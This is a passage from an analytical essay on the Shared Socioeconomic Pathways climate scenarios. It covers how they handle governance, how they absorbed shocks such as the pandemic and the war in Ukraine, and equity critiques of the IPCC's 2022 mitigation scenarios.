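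The SSPs leave out climate change by rule, and letting politics respond to warming would break that rule. If governance in SSP3 depended on warming, there would be a different SSP3 for each level of warming, and studies of climate damage would no longer have a fixed starting point. One solution is to keep publishing each pathway without warming and calculate the political response separately for each warming level. Researchers could then still compare outcomes with and without warming, but the set of scenarios would be larger and more complicated.

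Comparing several models helps only if they are built differently. The three GDP teams nearly always projected that poor countries would catch up with rich ones, because the teams shared a theory of growth. If every political model calculates institutions from income and schooling, several of them will show no institutional collapse, and readers may mistake that shared result for independent evidence.

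### Forecasts, values and power

Leaving politics out of a scenario also requires a guess about how governments will behave. A researcher who uses the standard figures without any political variable assumes that government is never an obstacle, which few political scientists would accept. A common objection to including politics is that political change is too hard to forecast, so a projection of governance in 2080 is a guess presented with false precision. The projections of Andrijevic and colleagues support this objection in one respect, since their method can't produce a sudden decline.

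Scenarios also don't have to predict when or where a state will fail. A modeller could specify that in SSP3 a certain number of countries decline as fast as the worst-performing countries have since 1995, and then work out what follows. This requires a record of past declines, and forecasting skill matters only for attaching a probability to the decline. Expert elicitation is less certain to help, because specialists may favour futures they recognise, as local people in Flensburg did, unless the organisers ask them to consider breakdowns.

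Others object that political indicators reflect the values of the people who make them. The V-Dem index used for the rule-of-law projection includes individual liberty, which not every government or citizen would consider central to good governance. The World Bank's indicators are based on perceptions, including those of businesses, whose idea of good regulation may differ from their workers'. Andrijevic and colleagues concede that any line between good and weak governance involves a value judgement. They define theirs so that half of all countries fall below it in 2015.

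How governance is scored affects the results once the scores enter a model. In the study by Bertram and colleagues, a region with a low score gets a lower carbon price and more time to cut its emissions. Some governments would welcome that, and others might resent the suggestion that they can't enforce their own laws. IIASA's *Rebuilding trust in global climate mitigation scenarios* states that climate scenarios in general are not value-neutral and that policymakers should understand the assumptions in them. Because governance scores involve judgements, modellers have reason to publish projections with several indicators and to keep the six parts of the score separate. Leaving governance out wouldn't avoid judgement, since the usual assumption that all governments are equally capable is one too.

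The objection about power is harder to answer, because a governance score measures how well a state works but gives little information about whose interests it serves. In *A new scenario architecture to capture granularity of governance*, Sarkki, Rasmus and colleagues (2026) criticise global models for assuming roughly one style of government within each pathway. They propose keeping the SSPs and combining each with several "Shared Governance Assumptions", or ways of making decisions. For example, the state decides from the top down under hierarchical governance, public agencies negotiate with the groups affected under collaborative governance, and previously excluded groups gain a say under affirmative governance.

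Their method has six steps:

1. Choose a goal, a place and the group of people whose point of view matters.
2. Map who makes the relevant decisions there now, and how.
3. Choose one or more pathways.
4. Choose the ways of governing to compare.
5. Combine them in a table, leaving out combinations that make no sense.
6. Work out what opportunities the chosen group would have in each combination.

The results of the last step are the "Detailed Governance Assumptions".

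Sarkki and colleagues illustrate this with reindeer herding in Finland, where both Indigenous Sámi and ethnic Finns keep herds. They describe three sustainable futures. In "Half Earth", a hierarchical government protects half of the planet's surface, which could drive herders off their land or at least end their way of life. In "Sharing the Planet", people and nature share the land through negotiation, but herders still have to compete with other land users. In "Rights for Life", governance is affirmative. All three would count as versions of SSP1, and a government effectiveness score could be equally high in each, although the herders' prospects differ greatly.

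This approach covers what the scores miss, but it produces stories rather than numbers that an IAM can use. Sarkki and colleagues present it as a concept that still needs testing, and they judged for themselves which combinations make sense. It also requires a lot of local knowledge, so it suits a study of one region better than a global set of scenarios. A shared set could still borrow the first step. If scenario writers have to state whose goals they are judging by, they can't present one group's success as everyone's.

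Leininger and colleagues acknowledge that politics raises the question of who has a voice in developing scenarios, but set it aside as beyond the scope of their comment. Several of their proposals depend on the answer. They want diverse perspectives in the expert elicitation and a broader range of people writing scenarios, but don't specify how to choose them. The comment's six authors all work at institutions in Europe or Canada, and the longer paper's 22 authors work in Europe, Canada and the United States. If they recruit experts mainly through their own networks, a small group in rich countries will again write the political futures of Nigeria and Somalia, now as quantitative projections.

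## The pandemic and the war in Ukraine against the scenarios

The first population and GDP projections for the SSPs date from 2013 and run smoothly to 2100. The COVID-19 pandemic began in 2020, and Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. These events show how far a sudden shock can push the world off a smooth projection, and how modellers respond. They can't show which pathway is right, because the pathways are not forecasts and a few years are weak evidence about a century.

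O'Neill and colleagues left open whether a surprise might turn a pathway towards another corner of the two axes. They thought pathways that turned in this way might be especially useful for studying how fast societies can change, and whether the next few decades could rule out some later futures. A pandemic might cause such a turn. For example, a world on the cooperative SSP1 path could drift towards SSP3 if governments hoarded vaccines and never fully reopened their borders.

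### How far events departed from the projections

Dellink and colleagues at the OECD compared the old SSP2 GDP growth rates with updated ones for the G7 countries and sub-Saharan Africa, and concluded that the old projections had "fared better for some regions than for others". They list volatile resource prices, the pandemic and the war among the changes since 2012, so a gap between the old SSP figures and actual incomes has several causes.

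Comparison with forecasts made just before the pandemic isolates its effect better. According to the World Bank's *Rebuilding economies after COVID-19*, world GDP fell by 3.1% in 2020, and the bank expected it to be $2.5 trillion below the pre-pandemic forecast in 2025. That is less than 3% of world output, but the expected shortfall was 8% in South Asia, about 6% in East Asia and the Pacific, and 4% in Latin America. The World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects, June 2022* (2022) expected rich economies to be back on their earlier trend by 2024 and developing economies to be about 5% below theirs. The same report expected world growth to slow from 5.7% in 2021 to 2.9% in 2022. It attributed the slowdown to the war in Ukraine and to the end of the post-lockdown rebound and of government support, so the war's share is hard to separate.

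Population also departed from the projections, mostly for reasons other than the pandemic and the war. KC, Dhakad and colleagues (2024) report in *Updating the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs) Global Population and Human Capital Projections* that in 2020 the world had about 200 million more people than the 2013 version of SSP2 had projected, a gap of 2% globally and 6% in Africa. They estimate that the pandemic caused about 20 million excess deaths between 2020 and 2025, which would narrow the global gap by a tenth. Birth rates in many poorer countries had fallen more slowly than expected, and people were living longer than expected. In 2015 to 2019, life expectancy at birth was 69.8 years for men and 74.9 for women, against projections of 68.4 and 73.0.

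Some countries departed much further from the projections. Life expectancy for Syrian men was 13 years below the projection because of a civil war that began the year after the projection's base year. For men in Botswana, it was 14 years above the projection, and HIV treatment probably explains much of the difference. The projections had treated Botswana as a high-HIV country, and antiretroviral drugs have greatly improved survival in such countries.

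Energy use fell in 2020 as travel and industry shut down, then recovered quickly. After the invasion, European countries sharply cut their purchases of Russian gas. The revised SSP release of 2024 covers population and GDP but has no energy figures to compare with these changes. Riahi and van Vuuren's *New release of the socioeconomic projections of the SSPs (version 3.0)* leaves energy, land use and emissions for the IAM teams to update later.

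### The 2024 release

*Updated Demographic and Economic Projections for Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs)* (Riahi, Dellink and colleagues, 2023) set out four phases for the revision: new numbers for the existing pathways, then new or longer narratives, then added or replacement pathways, and finally changes to the framework itself. The modellers opened the draft numbers to public review in the summer of 2023 and released the final version in January 2024. This completed only the first phase, so the new numbers are still paired with narratives written before the pandemic.

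The population team moved the base year from 2010 to 2020 but left its assumptions for 2050 and 2100 largely unchanged. Those assumptions came from trends up to 2010 and a survey of demographers in 2010 and 2011. The new starting point still changed the results a great deal. Small differences in 2020 grow over eighty years, particularly where birth rates are high, as these SSP2 figures from KC and colleagues show.

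| Country | 2020 population compared with the 2013 projection | Projected for 2100, 2013 version | Projected for 2100, new version | Change for 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | +9% | 314 million | 491 million | +57% |
| Egypt | +12% | 134 million | 201 million | +50% |
| Ethiopia | +12% | 190 million | 283 million | +49% |
| Nigeria | +2% | 576 million | 697 million | +21% |
| China | +3% | 754 million | 800 million | +6% |
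| India | 0% | 1,569 million | 1,392 million | −11% |
| United States | 0% | 466 million | 406 million | −13% |

Africa's projected population in 2100 rose by 35%, to 3.55 billion. Goujon and KC (2024), in *Updating Population Projections for Africa*, attribute the increase to a faster fall in child deaths and a slower fall in birth rates. The projected world population in 2100 rose from 12.6 to 14.5 billion in SSP3, but only from about 7 to 7.4 billion in SSP1.

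Income figures also changed for reasons unrelated to any crisis. The new release measures GDP in 2017 prices instead of 2005 prices and uses newer comparisons of the cost of living between countries. Dellink and colleagues chart projected incomes in Ghana and the United States and mark this step with multipliers of 2.5 and 1.3, apparently in that order. If so, the changes in measurement alone nearly halve the measured ratio of US to Ghanaian income.

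Models that use the SSPs took time to adopt the new numbers. GCAM, a widely used IAM maintained at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, still used the 2013 SSP population and GDP figures when Zhao, Patel and colleagues (2024, *Core Model Proposal #399*) proposed replacing them.

### Shocks that enter once and fade

The revised projections include the pandemic and the war in their starting point, but no pathway has another pandemic or invasion after that.

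The OECD's GDP figures reflect the shocks through short-term forecasts from the OECD and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which cover the economic effects of geopolitical events up to the third quarter of 2023. They therefore exclude the war in Gaza, which began a week after that quarter ended. Crespo Cuaresma and Zellmann use IMF forecasts for 2020 to 2025, and their pathways diverge after that. Their growth model is estimated on data that end in 2019 and are measured in five-year steps, which partly smooth out one-year slumps in the historical data.

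KC and colleagues lowered life expectancy for the pandemic but assumed, as the UN did, that it would return to its earlier path by 2023. They noted that long COVID could raise death rates for longer, but left it out for lack of firm evidence. The assumption has held up well globally. UN figures summarised by Our World in Data show life expectancy in 2022 at roughly its 2019 level. They also assumed that fertility would stall until 2025 in low-fertility countries, and left other countries unadjusted because they had too little data. They estimated education in 2020 by extending trends from earlier censuses and surveys, so their estimates do not account for children who left school during the pandemic and never returned.

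For Ukraine, the team assumed that nine million refugees left at once and that half would go home after the war ended, "by 2025". Another 1.17 million would leave to join their families. Three-quarters of those still abroad in 2025 would then return by 2050, leaving about 1.4 million abroad for good. The war was still going on well into 2025, so at least the timing was wrong. The UN's 2024 projections put Ukraine's population at 15.3 million in 2100 (Hodunova, 2024, *Ukraine's population could drop to 15.3 million by end of century*), compared with more than 40 million before the invasion. The war is only part of the reason, since low birth rates and emigration had been shrinking the population for decades.

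The design of the projections makes most of these effects disappear by 2100. The demographers drew a straight line from each country's life expectancy in 2015–2019 to the 2100 level they had set in the first version. Life expectancy for Syrian men therefore starts many years lower because of the war, but by 2100 it reaches the level it would have reached without the war. For migration, the team averaged each country's flows from 1990 to 2020 after removing unusually large and small ones, which tends to exclude mass flight from a war.

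GDP projections behave similarly, because the convergence equation gives a country faster growth after a shock that lowers its current income but not its long-run income. At a convergence speed of 2% a year, an income 8% below its earlier path in 2025 is less than 2% below it by 2100. *SSP economic growth projections* (Koch and Leimbach, 2023), an earlier update that included the pandemic, removed the loss entirely by 2100. To preserve the original narrative, it joined the new data to the old end-of-century incomes per person. A country 8% behind in 2025 then needs only about 0.1 percentage points of extra growth a year to catch up with its old projection.

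This treatment is reasonable if a crisis only interrupts growth, but wrong if it also lowers the long-run level of output, for instance by emptying schools, driving out doctors and engineers or bringing a worse government to power.

### Whether a century-long scenario should contain pandemics and wars

Nobody can know when the next pandemic will come, so any date in a scenario is arbitrary. If one team puts a pandemic in 2045 and another puts it in 2060, their estimates of hunger in 2050 may differ because of the dates rather than anything they wanted to compare. The SSPs exist mainly to give teams common assumptions, and random shocks would weaken that common basis.

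A single shock is also small compared with the differences between pathways. Average income in 2100 is about seven times as high in SSP5 as in SSP3, whereas the worst pandemic in a century caused a loss of a few per cent. Surprises can also be good, as in Botswana. Growth rates estimated from history already reflect past recessions and wars, so adding more to the projections could count them twice. That objection applies better to the IIASA projections than to the OECD's, in which the lasting effects of a country's past troubles fade out.

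KC and colleagues also offer a more general defence. Their launch slides, *Updating SSPs' Population and Human Capital Projections* (2024), state that a "projection cannot be wrong", because it only works out what a set of assumptions implies. That is reasonable for SSP3 or SSP5 but not for SSP2, because the same slides describe an attempt to make the medium scenario a forecast, and IIASA's *Update of the human core of the SSPs* calls SSP2 the most likely path for each country. O'Neill and colleagues had insisted that SSP2 was no more probable than the others. If demographers now present it as the most likely future, it is fair to ask why it includes no pandemic in eighty years.

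Shocks that average out across the world can still leave poor countries worse off, since better health in Botswana does nothing for Syria. If the World Bank's forecasts are right, rich countries recovered fully from the pandemic and developing ones did not, so each further shock like it would widen the gap. Suppose such a shock comes every fifteen years and permanently lowers developing countries' incomes by 5%. After five of them, in 2100, those incomes would be 23% lower than projected, and the ratio of rich to poor countries' incomes would be 29% larger. Developing countries' yearly growth would be only about a third of a percentage point lower, so shocks of this size would slow the catching up in the GDP projections without stopping it. Larger or more frequent shocks, or long civil wars, would have a larger effect.

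Smooth paths can also hide damage that depends on timing. A flood does more harm to a country whose government has just spent its reserves on a pandemic, and a projection of average income for that decade won't show the extra harm.

SSP3, the worst case in the set, is milder than recent history in some respects. KC and colleagues subtract one year from each decade's gain in life expectancy in SSP3, leaving it eight years lower than in SSP2 by 2100. The war in Syria lowered men's life expectancy to 13 years below the projection in less than a decade. The pathways are more extreme on population size, where all except SSP2 lie outside the range that the UN considers 95% likely. But SSP3 is extreme because so many people are born, and a catastrophe that killed a large share of the population would look quite different.

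A compromise would keep the five smooth pathways and add variants with a standard shock, using the same date, size and affected countries in every study. The population team already publishes two variants of SSP2, one without migration and one with double the usual amount. Researchers could compare a pandemic variant with the ordinary SSP2 to measure the pandemic's effect, much as they now measure the effect of warming. Someone would still have to choose the shock, and a mild one would again reassure people more than it should. KC and colleagues accept that the next revision has to go beyond a simple update. They list the pandemic, the Syrian civil war and the invasion of Ukraine among the shocks that came after their original assumptions, and recommend building in feedback from environmental change.

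Some researchers have added shocks to SSP-based projections, as Petrova and colleagues did with simulated civil wars. *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes* (2026) argues that techniques for quantifying short-lived disruptions along a pathway are underdeveloped, and offers a more general method. It extends cross-impact balance analysis, in which experts list factors such as trade and the quality of institutions, and score in a table how strongly each state of one factor encourages or discourages each state of the others. A computer then searches for combinations of states that fit together. To build a pathway, it repeats the search period by period.

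The usual version can already add random outside shocks. The paper adds temporary departures from a stable state, and separate "worlds" in which the influences themselves differ. After a pandemic, trade might fall for five years and then recover because nothing else has changed. Or governments might come to see dependence on foreign suppliers as a danger, so that falling trade encourages more restrictions and the old pattern doesn't come back. The paper also examines the unexpected outcomes that appear when the scores in the table are uncertain, which is useful because experts will disagree about how governments would react. Someone still has to write the table, and the pathways are described by states such as "high" or "low" trade, which modellers would have to turn into population and GDP figures before an IAM could use them.

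## Inequality between countries in the IPCC's 2022 mitigation scenarios

Buhaug and Vestby object that poor countries get rich too easily in the SSPs. Other critics, many of them in India and Africa, seem to object that climate scenarios keep poor countries poor. They focus on the mitigation scenarios in the mitigation volume of AR6, which the IPCC published in April 2022. Most of the model runs in that volume are built on an SSP.

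The IPCC chapter *Mitigation pathways compatible with long-term goals* assesses 1,202 of the more than 2,000 scenarios that modelling teams submitted. Kanitkar, Mythri and Jayaraman (2024), three researchers working in India, examined 556 of them in *Equity assessment of global mitigation pathways in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report*. All 556 limit warming to between 1.5 and 2°C and report results for ten world regions, so rich and poor regions can be compared. The researchers found that present inequalities in income, energy use and emissions continue to 2050 across the whole set.

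### What the scenarios project for 2050

In *Climate Justice and Equitable Futures*, Kanitkar and Jayaraman (2025) give the regional averages for scenarios that keep warming to about 1.5°C. In 2010 dollars adjusted for price differences, income per person rises from about $3,000 in 2020 to $9,000 in 2050 in Sub-Saharan Africa, and from $55,000 to $72,000 in North America. The world average rises from $14,000 to $27,000. Four regions, home to more than half of humanity, stay below it throughout: Sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia, the Middle East and the rest of Asia outside China and the rich Pacific countries.

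The Indian news site ThePrint compared the projections with actual incomes in 2021, when the world average was $18,603 and the US average $69,287. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the shortfall, because the 2021 figures appear to be in 2021 prices and the projections are in 2010 prices. But even adjusted for inflation, the projected average income in Africa in 2050 would be well below the 2021 world average.

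Inequality looks even greater in consumption of goods and services than in GDP, with consumption reaching about $3,000 per person in Sub-Saharan Africa and $59,000 in North America. An earlier briefing on the same scenarios, by Jayaraman, Kanitkar and Mythri (2023), shows that the two measures use different units. The GDP figures adjust for the lower cost of living in poor countries and the consumption figures apparently do not, so some of the extra inequality in consumption is probably due to how it is measured.

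The gap in energy use is also large. According to the briefing, a North American in 2050 uses six to eight times as much energy as a person in Sub-Saharan Africa and about five times as much as a person in South Asia. These figures include renewable energy, so limits on fossil fuels alone do not explain them. In *Existing climate mitigation scenarios perpetuate colonial inequalities*, Hickel and Slamersak (2022) report that the scenarios they reviewed keep energy use per person in the Global North 2.3 times as high as in the Global South, on average. The two results are compatible because the briefing compares the richest region with the poorest, while the paper compares the whole Global North with the whole Global South, which presumably includes China. They also report that large gaps last for the rest of the century even in the more equal scenarios.

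For the comparisons that follow, Jayaraman and colleagues use the UN climate convention's list of developed countries, which includes Russia and much of eastern Europe. They find that in the scenarios, North America and the rich Pacific countries use the most fossil fuel per person in 2050, while Sub-Saharan Africa and Latin America no longer use coal. Raising the temperature limit from 1.5 to 2°C lets the world emit more carbon dioxide, and much of the extra allowance goes to fossil fuel use in developed countries.

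Carbon removal and storage offset part of these emissions. In the 1.5°C scenarios, 65 to 85% of carbon storage before the world reaches net zero takes place in developing countries. Those countries have more than four-fifths of the world's people, so the amount stored per person is not clearly higher there. The critics have a stronger case on responsibility, since developed countries produced 44% of the carbon dioxide emitted between 1990 and 2019, excluding land use, and a larger share before 1990.

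Storing carbon in new forests or energy crops also takes land that could grow food. *Projecting a food insecure world* (2024) notes that every pathway in AR6 that meets the 1.5 or 2°C limit relies on rapidly expanding land-based measures. Kanitkar and Jayaraman report that the risk of hunger is higher in the stricter 1.5°C scenarios, and that the models do not require hunger to end. Modellers usually suggest that governments could use carbon revenues to help the people affected, but the model runs do not include that help.

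These averages depend on which teams submitted scenarios. Two models, REMIND from Potsdam and MESSAGEix from IIASA, supplied 49% of the 556 scenarios, and the only model from a developing country, Brazil's COFFEE, supplied 6%. Kanitkar and Jayaraman criticise the IPCC for reporting medians from such an unrepresentative collection. Their own averages have the same weakness, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern, which they find across models.

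### The 80% cut for Africa

A widely repeated figure comes from *Modelling injustice*, an article published by African Arguments in April 2024. It states that the scenarios require Africa to cut emissions by 80% by 2030, compared with 50 to 55% for North America and Europe. The article doesn't specify which model or gas these percentages refer to.

The 80% figure is probably an average for Sub-Saharan Africa in the MESSAGEix scenarios. Kanitkar and Jayaraman calculated average yearly cuts between 2020 and 2030 in the two models with the most scenarios, MESSAGEix and REMIND, and found that Sub-Saharan Africa has the largest cuts in both. Its cuts are 16% a year in MESSAGEix, or about 82% over the decade, and 10% a year in REMIND, or about 65%.

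Much of Sub-Saharan Africa's carbon dioxide comes from clearing land rather than burning fuel, and a model can cut those emissions quickly by assuming that deforestation ends. An 80% cut in the region's emissions would therefore not necessarily mean closing most of its power stations, though it could still hurt farmers who need new land. The region's total emissions are also small. Critics are right that the steepest percentage cuts fall on the poorest region, but the scenarios do not require any government to make them.

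### Where the inequality comes from

Much of the inequality is already in the income projections, before any climate action is modelled. Modellers usually take these projections from an SSP, most often SSP2. Energy use in the models closely follows income, so a region with a low income projection also ends up with low energy use.

The models could in principle correct this by moving resources from rich to poor regions, but many are set up to prevent it. Models that maximise the world's welfare often assume that well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption. An extra dollar then adds w/c to total welfare, where c is a person's consumption and w is the weight the model gives that person. With equal weights, a dollar does 40 times as much good for someone living on $1,000 as for someone living on $40,000, so the model would transfer money until their consumption was equal. To stop this,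 modellers use "Negishi weights", which make w proportional to c. The richer person then counts 40 times as much, w/c is the same for both, and a transfer no longer raises total welfare.

The weights prevent any redistribution beyond the growth that the SSP already includes. Kanitkar and Jayaraman overstate this when they write that the method freezes income inequality at its existing level, since the ratio of North American to African incomes falls by more than half in their own figures.

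Another cause is that many of the models minimise the total global cost, often with one carbon price everywhere. Each region then cuts emissions until cutting one more tonne would cost more than that price. *Advancing representations of equity and justice in climate mitigation futures* (Pachauri, Brutschin and colleagues, 2026) explains that this often puts the largest near-term cuts in regions with low incomes and weak institutions. Building a new solar plant in a developing country can be cheaper than replacing a working gas plant in a rich one.

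An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Two regions must cut 90 million tonnes between them. The cost of cutting one more tonne rises by $2 for every million tonnes cut in the rich region, and by $1 in the poor region. The total cost is lowest when the rich region cuts 30 million tonnes and the poor region 60 million, because the next tonne then costs $60 in both. The table compares that outcome with two others in which governments have agreed that the rich region is responsible for 75 million tonnes and the poor region for 15 million.

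| Arrangement | Cost to rich region | Cost to poor region | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts happen where they are cheapest, and each region pays for its own | $0.9 billion | $1.8 billion | $2.7 billion |
| Each region makes the cuts it is responsible for at home | $5.6 billion | $0.1 billion | $5.7 billion |
| The rich region pays the poor one $60 a tonne to make 45 million tonnes of its cuts | $3.6 billion | Gains $0.9 billion | $2.7 billion |

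The first and last arrangements have the same cuts in the same places, but the poor region loses money in one and gains in the other. A cost-minimising model determines where the cuts are made but gives no basis for choosing between the two ways of paying for them.

Most AR6 scenarios have no rule that settles who pays by sharing the effort between countries. The IPCC's summary for policymakers states that most of them make no explicit assumptions about global equity. Pachauri and colleagues point out that modellers paid more attention to effort sharing under the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding targets for developed countries only. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, every country chooses its own target, and the researchers suggest that this change may be why modellers did less of this work before AR6.

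### Two meanings of convergence

Critics can fault the same projection both for letting poor countries catch up too fast and for leaving them too far behind. The growth equation behind the SSPs shrinks the ratio between rich and poor countries' incomes, but the gap in dollars can widen for decades at the same time. Suppose a poor country's income of $1,000 grows by 3.2% a year, the average for the twelve poorest countries in the OECD's version of SSP3, and a rich country's income of $40,000 grows by 1%. The table shows the result after 40 years, next to the averages for Sub-Saharan Africa and North America in the 1.5°C scenarios.

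| | Example, start | Example, after 40 years | Scenarios, 2020 | Scenarios, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer income | $1,000 | $3,500 | $3,000 | $9,000 |
| Richer income | $40,000 | $59,600 | $55,000 | $72,000 |
| Ratio | 40 | 17 | 18 | 8 |
| Gap | $39,000 | $56,000 | $52,000 | $63,000 |

In the example, the gap keeps widening for about 117 years, until the rich income is 3.2 times the poor one. From then on, 3.2% growth adds more to the poor income than 1% growth adds to the rich one. The incomes become equal after about 171 years. A scenario that ends in 2050 or 2100 can therefore assume that poor countries catch up very fast and still end with large inequalities.

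The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. drew attention to an early version of the Indian study in *The Most Important Climate Paper I've Read this Year*, writing that everyone gets richer in the scenarios but that Africans should expect to fall further behind. They do fall further behind when measured by the gap in dollars, but not by the ratio of incomes. The ratio is more useful for checking a growth model against history, since economists usually compare growth in percentages. The gap is more useful for comparing what people in different countries can afford, for instance when they compete for imported grain or vaccines.

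### Plausible forecasts and goals

The critics also judge the scenarios by different standards. Buhaug and Vestby ask whether the projections are plausible, given how poor countries have grown in the past, while Kanitkar and her colleagues ask whether anyone should aim for the world the scenarios describe. Pachauri and colleagues note that income inequality in SSP2 falls about twice as fast as it has in recent years, which makes SSP2 an optimistic forecast. But it is a poor goal if Sub-Saharan Africa reaches only $9,000 per person by 2050.

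Both criticisms can be right, and accepting the first makes the second more serious. If Africa grows more slowly than the scenarios assume, as it often has, inequality in 2050 will be worse than Kanitkar and colleagues report. But a better forecast would include slower growth and more crises in poor countries, while a better goal would include faster growth there or less consumption in rich countries. One scenario can't do both, so each scenario in a set needs to be labelled as a forecast or a goal.

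Governments have used the IPCC's scenarios as goals. In the median 1.5°C scenario, greenhouse gas emissions in 2030 are 43% lower than in 2019. The IPCC presented this as a projection, with a range of 34 to 60%. At the 2022 UN climate conference, as Kanitkar and Jayaraman describe, governments adopted a decision text in which the 1.5°C limit "requires" this reduction. They did the same at the 2023 conference. None of these texts specified how countries should divide the cut, so governments unknowingly accepted the division built into the median scenario along with the figure.

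Defenders sometimes describe the scenarios as realistic, which would explain why they contain so much inequality. Kanitkar and Jayaraman respond that the same scenarios are very optimistic about technology. They assume that the world will store hundreds of billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide, but not that it will end extreme poverty. This is a good criticism, because no one has stored carbon on anything like that scale. However, the scenarios are also optimistic about income, which weakens the criticism. Incomes in Sub-Saharan Africa grow by more than 3% a year in them, well above the region's long-run record.

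### Growth in every country

In *Post-Growth and the Lack of Diversity in the Scenario Framework*, El Skaf (2025), a philosopher of science, points out that all five SSPs also assume economic growth in both the Global North and the Global South until 2100, though less in SSP3 and SSP4. Economic growth has usually raised emissions. A scenario that combines growth with a strict temperature limit therefore has to remove a lot of carbon later or assume that emissions can fall quickly while output rises.

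Post-growth, or degrowth, researchers want to test a third option in which rich countries, but not poor ones, stop pursuing growth or deliberately shrink some of their production. Hickel and Slamersak similarly argue that rich countries should use less energy, which would cut emissions fast, and that poor countries should use enough for a decent life. They call this energy convergence, meaning that the absolute gap in energy use narrows, not only the ratio.

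If the rich country's income in the example stayed at $40,000, the ratio after 40 years would be 11 instead of 17, and the gap would shrink slightly to about $36,500. The poor country would still have only $3,500 per person. Lower growth in rich countries makes incomes more equal, but it makes people in poor countries better off only if it also leaves them more of the carbon budget (the amount of carbon dioxide the world can still emit within a temperature limit) or brings them more aid. It could also hurt them, since many poor countries depend on exports to rich ones. A post-growth scenario would need to model these effects to show that poor countries would benefit.

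El Skaf's argument doesn't depend on post-growth being desirable. The IPCC is supposed to inform policy without prescribing it, and he argues that including growth in every scenario makes a contested value judgement on governments' behalf. He answers the objection that voters would never accept an end to growth by arguing that researchers can only judge how feasible such a scenario is once someone has built it, so they should include it first and assess it afterwards. The same reasoning supports Buhaug and Vestby's request for scenarios in which some poor countries stagnate against their will.

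### The modellers' replies

One reply is already in the IPCC's summary for policymakers, which states that the scenarios are neither predictions nor forecasts, that they do not cover all possible futures, and that the IPCC is neutral about their assumptions. It adds that only about half of the modelled scenarios assume that emissions are cut wherever in the world it is cheapest, while the rest cover existing policies and cuts that differ between regions and sectors. Pachauri and colleagues note that modellers often justify a single worldwide carbon price as a way to see how a model behaves, and that others then mistake the result for policy advice.

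This reply is correct about what the scenarios are meant to do, but it gives modellers little reason to change anything. Governments, companies and journalists will keep using the median as a target because it is the number they have. Kanitkar and Jayaraman want the IPCC to state the regional assumptions wherever it publishes a global figure, which would help without new modelling.

A second reply separates where cuts happen from who pays for them, as in the last row of the table about the two regions. Pachauri, Pelz and colleagues (2022) estimated how much money would have to move. They started from the cheapest investments in cutting emissions in each region from 2020 to 2030, as reported in AR6. They then divided the total bill according to six possible measures of fairness:

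- responsibility, measured by carbon dioxide emissions since 1850 or since 1990
- capability, measured by income per person or by the value of existing buildings, machines and infrastructure per person
- need, measured by how many people lack a decent standard of living or by exposure to climate risk

The required flows between regions ranged from $248 billion to $1,581 billion a year, depending on the measure, in 2015 dollars adjusted for price differences. They were lowest when the researchers counted emissions since 1990, because China and other emerging economies have emitted a lot since then, and highest under the two measures of capability. Rich countries had promised developing countries $100 billion a year for climate action, which also had to cover adaptation. In 2024, governments agreed to raise this to at least $300 billion a year by 2035. The promises are in ordinary dollars,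 so they aren't directly comparable with the estimates, but they are clearly closer to the bottom of the range than the top.

Payments on this scale would answer the criticism that poor countries bear the cost of the cuts. PBL (2025), the Dutch environmental agency, explicitly states that the cheapest global path in its scenarios assumes high-income regions support cuts in low-income regions as well as making their own. Without that support, the path includes cuts that nobody has agreed to fund. In their later review, Pachauri and colleagues acknowledge that such large transfers face political opposition, and suggest combining smaller transfers with larger cuts in rich countries.

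These transfers do little about the other inequalities in the scenarios. Even $1,581 billion a year is only about $250 for each person in the developing world, and it would pay for clean energy and efficiency rather than raise general living standards. Incomes in Africa would still follow the SSP's low path. Paying for new forests there would not free the land under them for growing food, though the money might help people buy food from elsewhere.

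Some people are on both sides of this debate. Youba Sokona, a former IPCC vice-chair, told African Arguments that this kind of modelling perpetuates "a cycle of poverty and under-development". He also co-wrote the 2022 finance study and the 2026 review. In the review, he and his co-authors say that their own positions, mostly at well-funded institutions in the Global North, have shaped what they notice and what they miss.

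### Building fairness into the runs

Newer work tries to include fairness in the design of scenarios, whereas earlier studies usually calculated it afterwards. For example, Kanitkar and Jayaraman constructed two alternatives to the IPCC's median 1.5°C scenario without a large model. The world emits about 486 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2020 and 2050 in the IPCC scenario and nearly the same total in the alternatives, but in the alternatives developed countries cut faster and developing countries get more time before their emissions have to fall. Warming should be about the same, because it depends mainly on total emissions.

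In another exercise, they sorted 179 countries into five groups by development, using 15 indicators such as health, income and infrastructure. In their scenarios, every country's energy use moves towards 75 gigajoules per person by 2050, close to today's world average, and each country gets a fair share of the remaining carbon budget. To give the world a 50% chance of staying below 1.7°C, Germany would have to reach net zero by 2039, six years before its legal target. The scenarios show that fairer paths fit within the carbon budget, but they don't test whether German voters would accept one or industry could adapt in time.

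In *Exploring patterns of distributional justice in global climate change mitigation scenarios*, Scheifinger, Brutschin and colleagues (2026) checked 574 AR6 scenarios against five ideas of justice. They translated each idea into a requirement for how meat consumption and energy use for housing and transport should change across world regions.

| Idea of justice | What the scenario has to show |
|---|---|
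| Total utilitarian | The world total rises |
| Prioritarian | Regions that start with less gain more |
| Egalitarian | Regions converge |
| Sufficientarian | Every region reaches a minimum |
| Limitarian | Every region stays below a maximum |

For the two energy measures, between 71 and 94% of scenarios met at least one requirement, depending on the measure and how strict the thresholds were. The prioritarian pattern was the most common and the limitarian one the least common. No scenario kept meat consumption below the limit in every region, although that limit was slightly above what the World Health Organization recommends.

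A scenario can easily meet at least one of five requirements, even if everybody in it consumes more. The result still helps explain why modellers and critics disagree. The prioritarian pattern, in which the poor gain faster than the rich, resembles income convergence in the SSPs. A modeller may consider such a scenario fairly just, while Hickel and Slamersak, who want a limit on consumption in rich countries, see almost no justice in it.

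Scheifinger and colleagues also found no sign that the type of model limits which patterns of justice it can produce, or that strict climate targets rule any of them out. Most scenarios that met a requirement weren't designed to be fair, and their distribution mostly followed from the underlying SSP, usually SSP2. Kanitkar and her colleagues blame the models as well as the scenario design, and the Negishi weights are a good reason to do so. But the Scheifinger findings suggest that changing the inputs would achieve a lot even without rebuilding the models.

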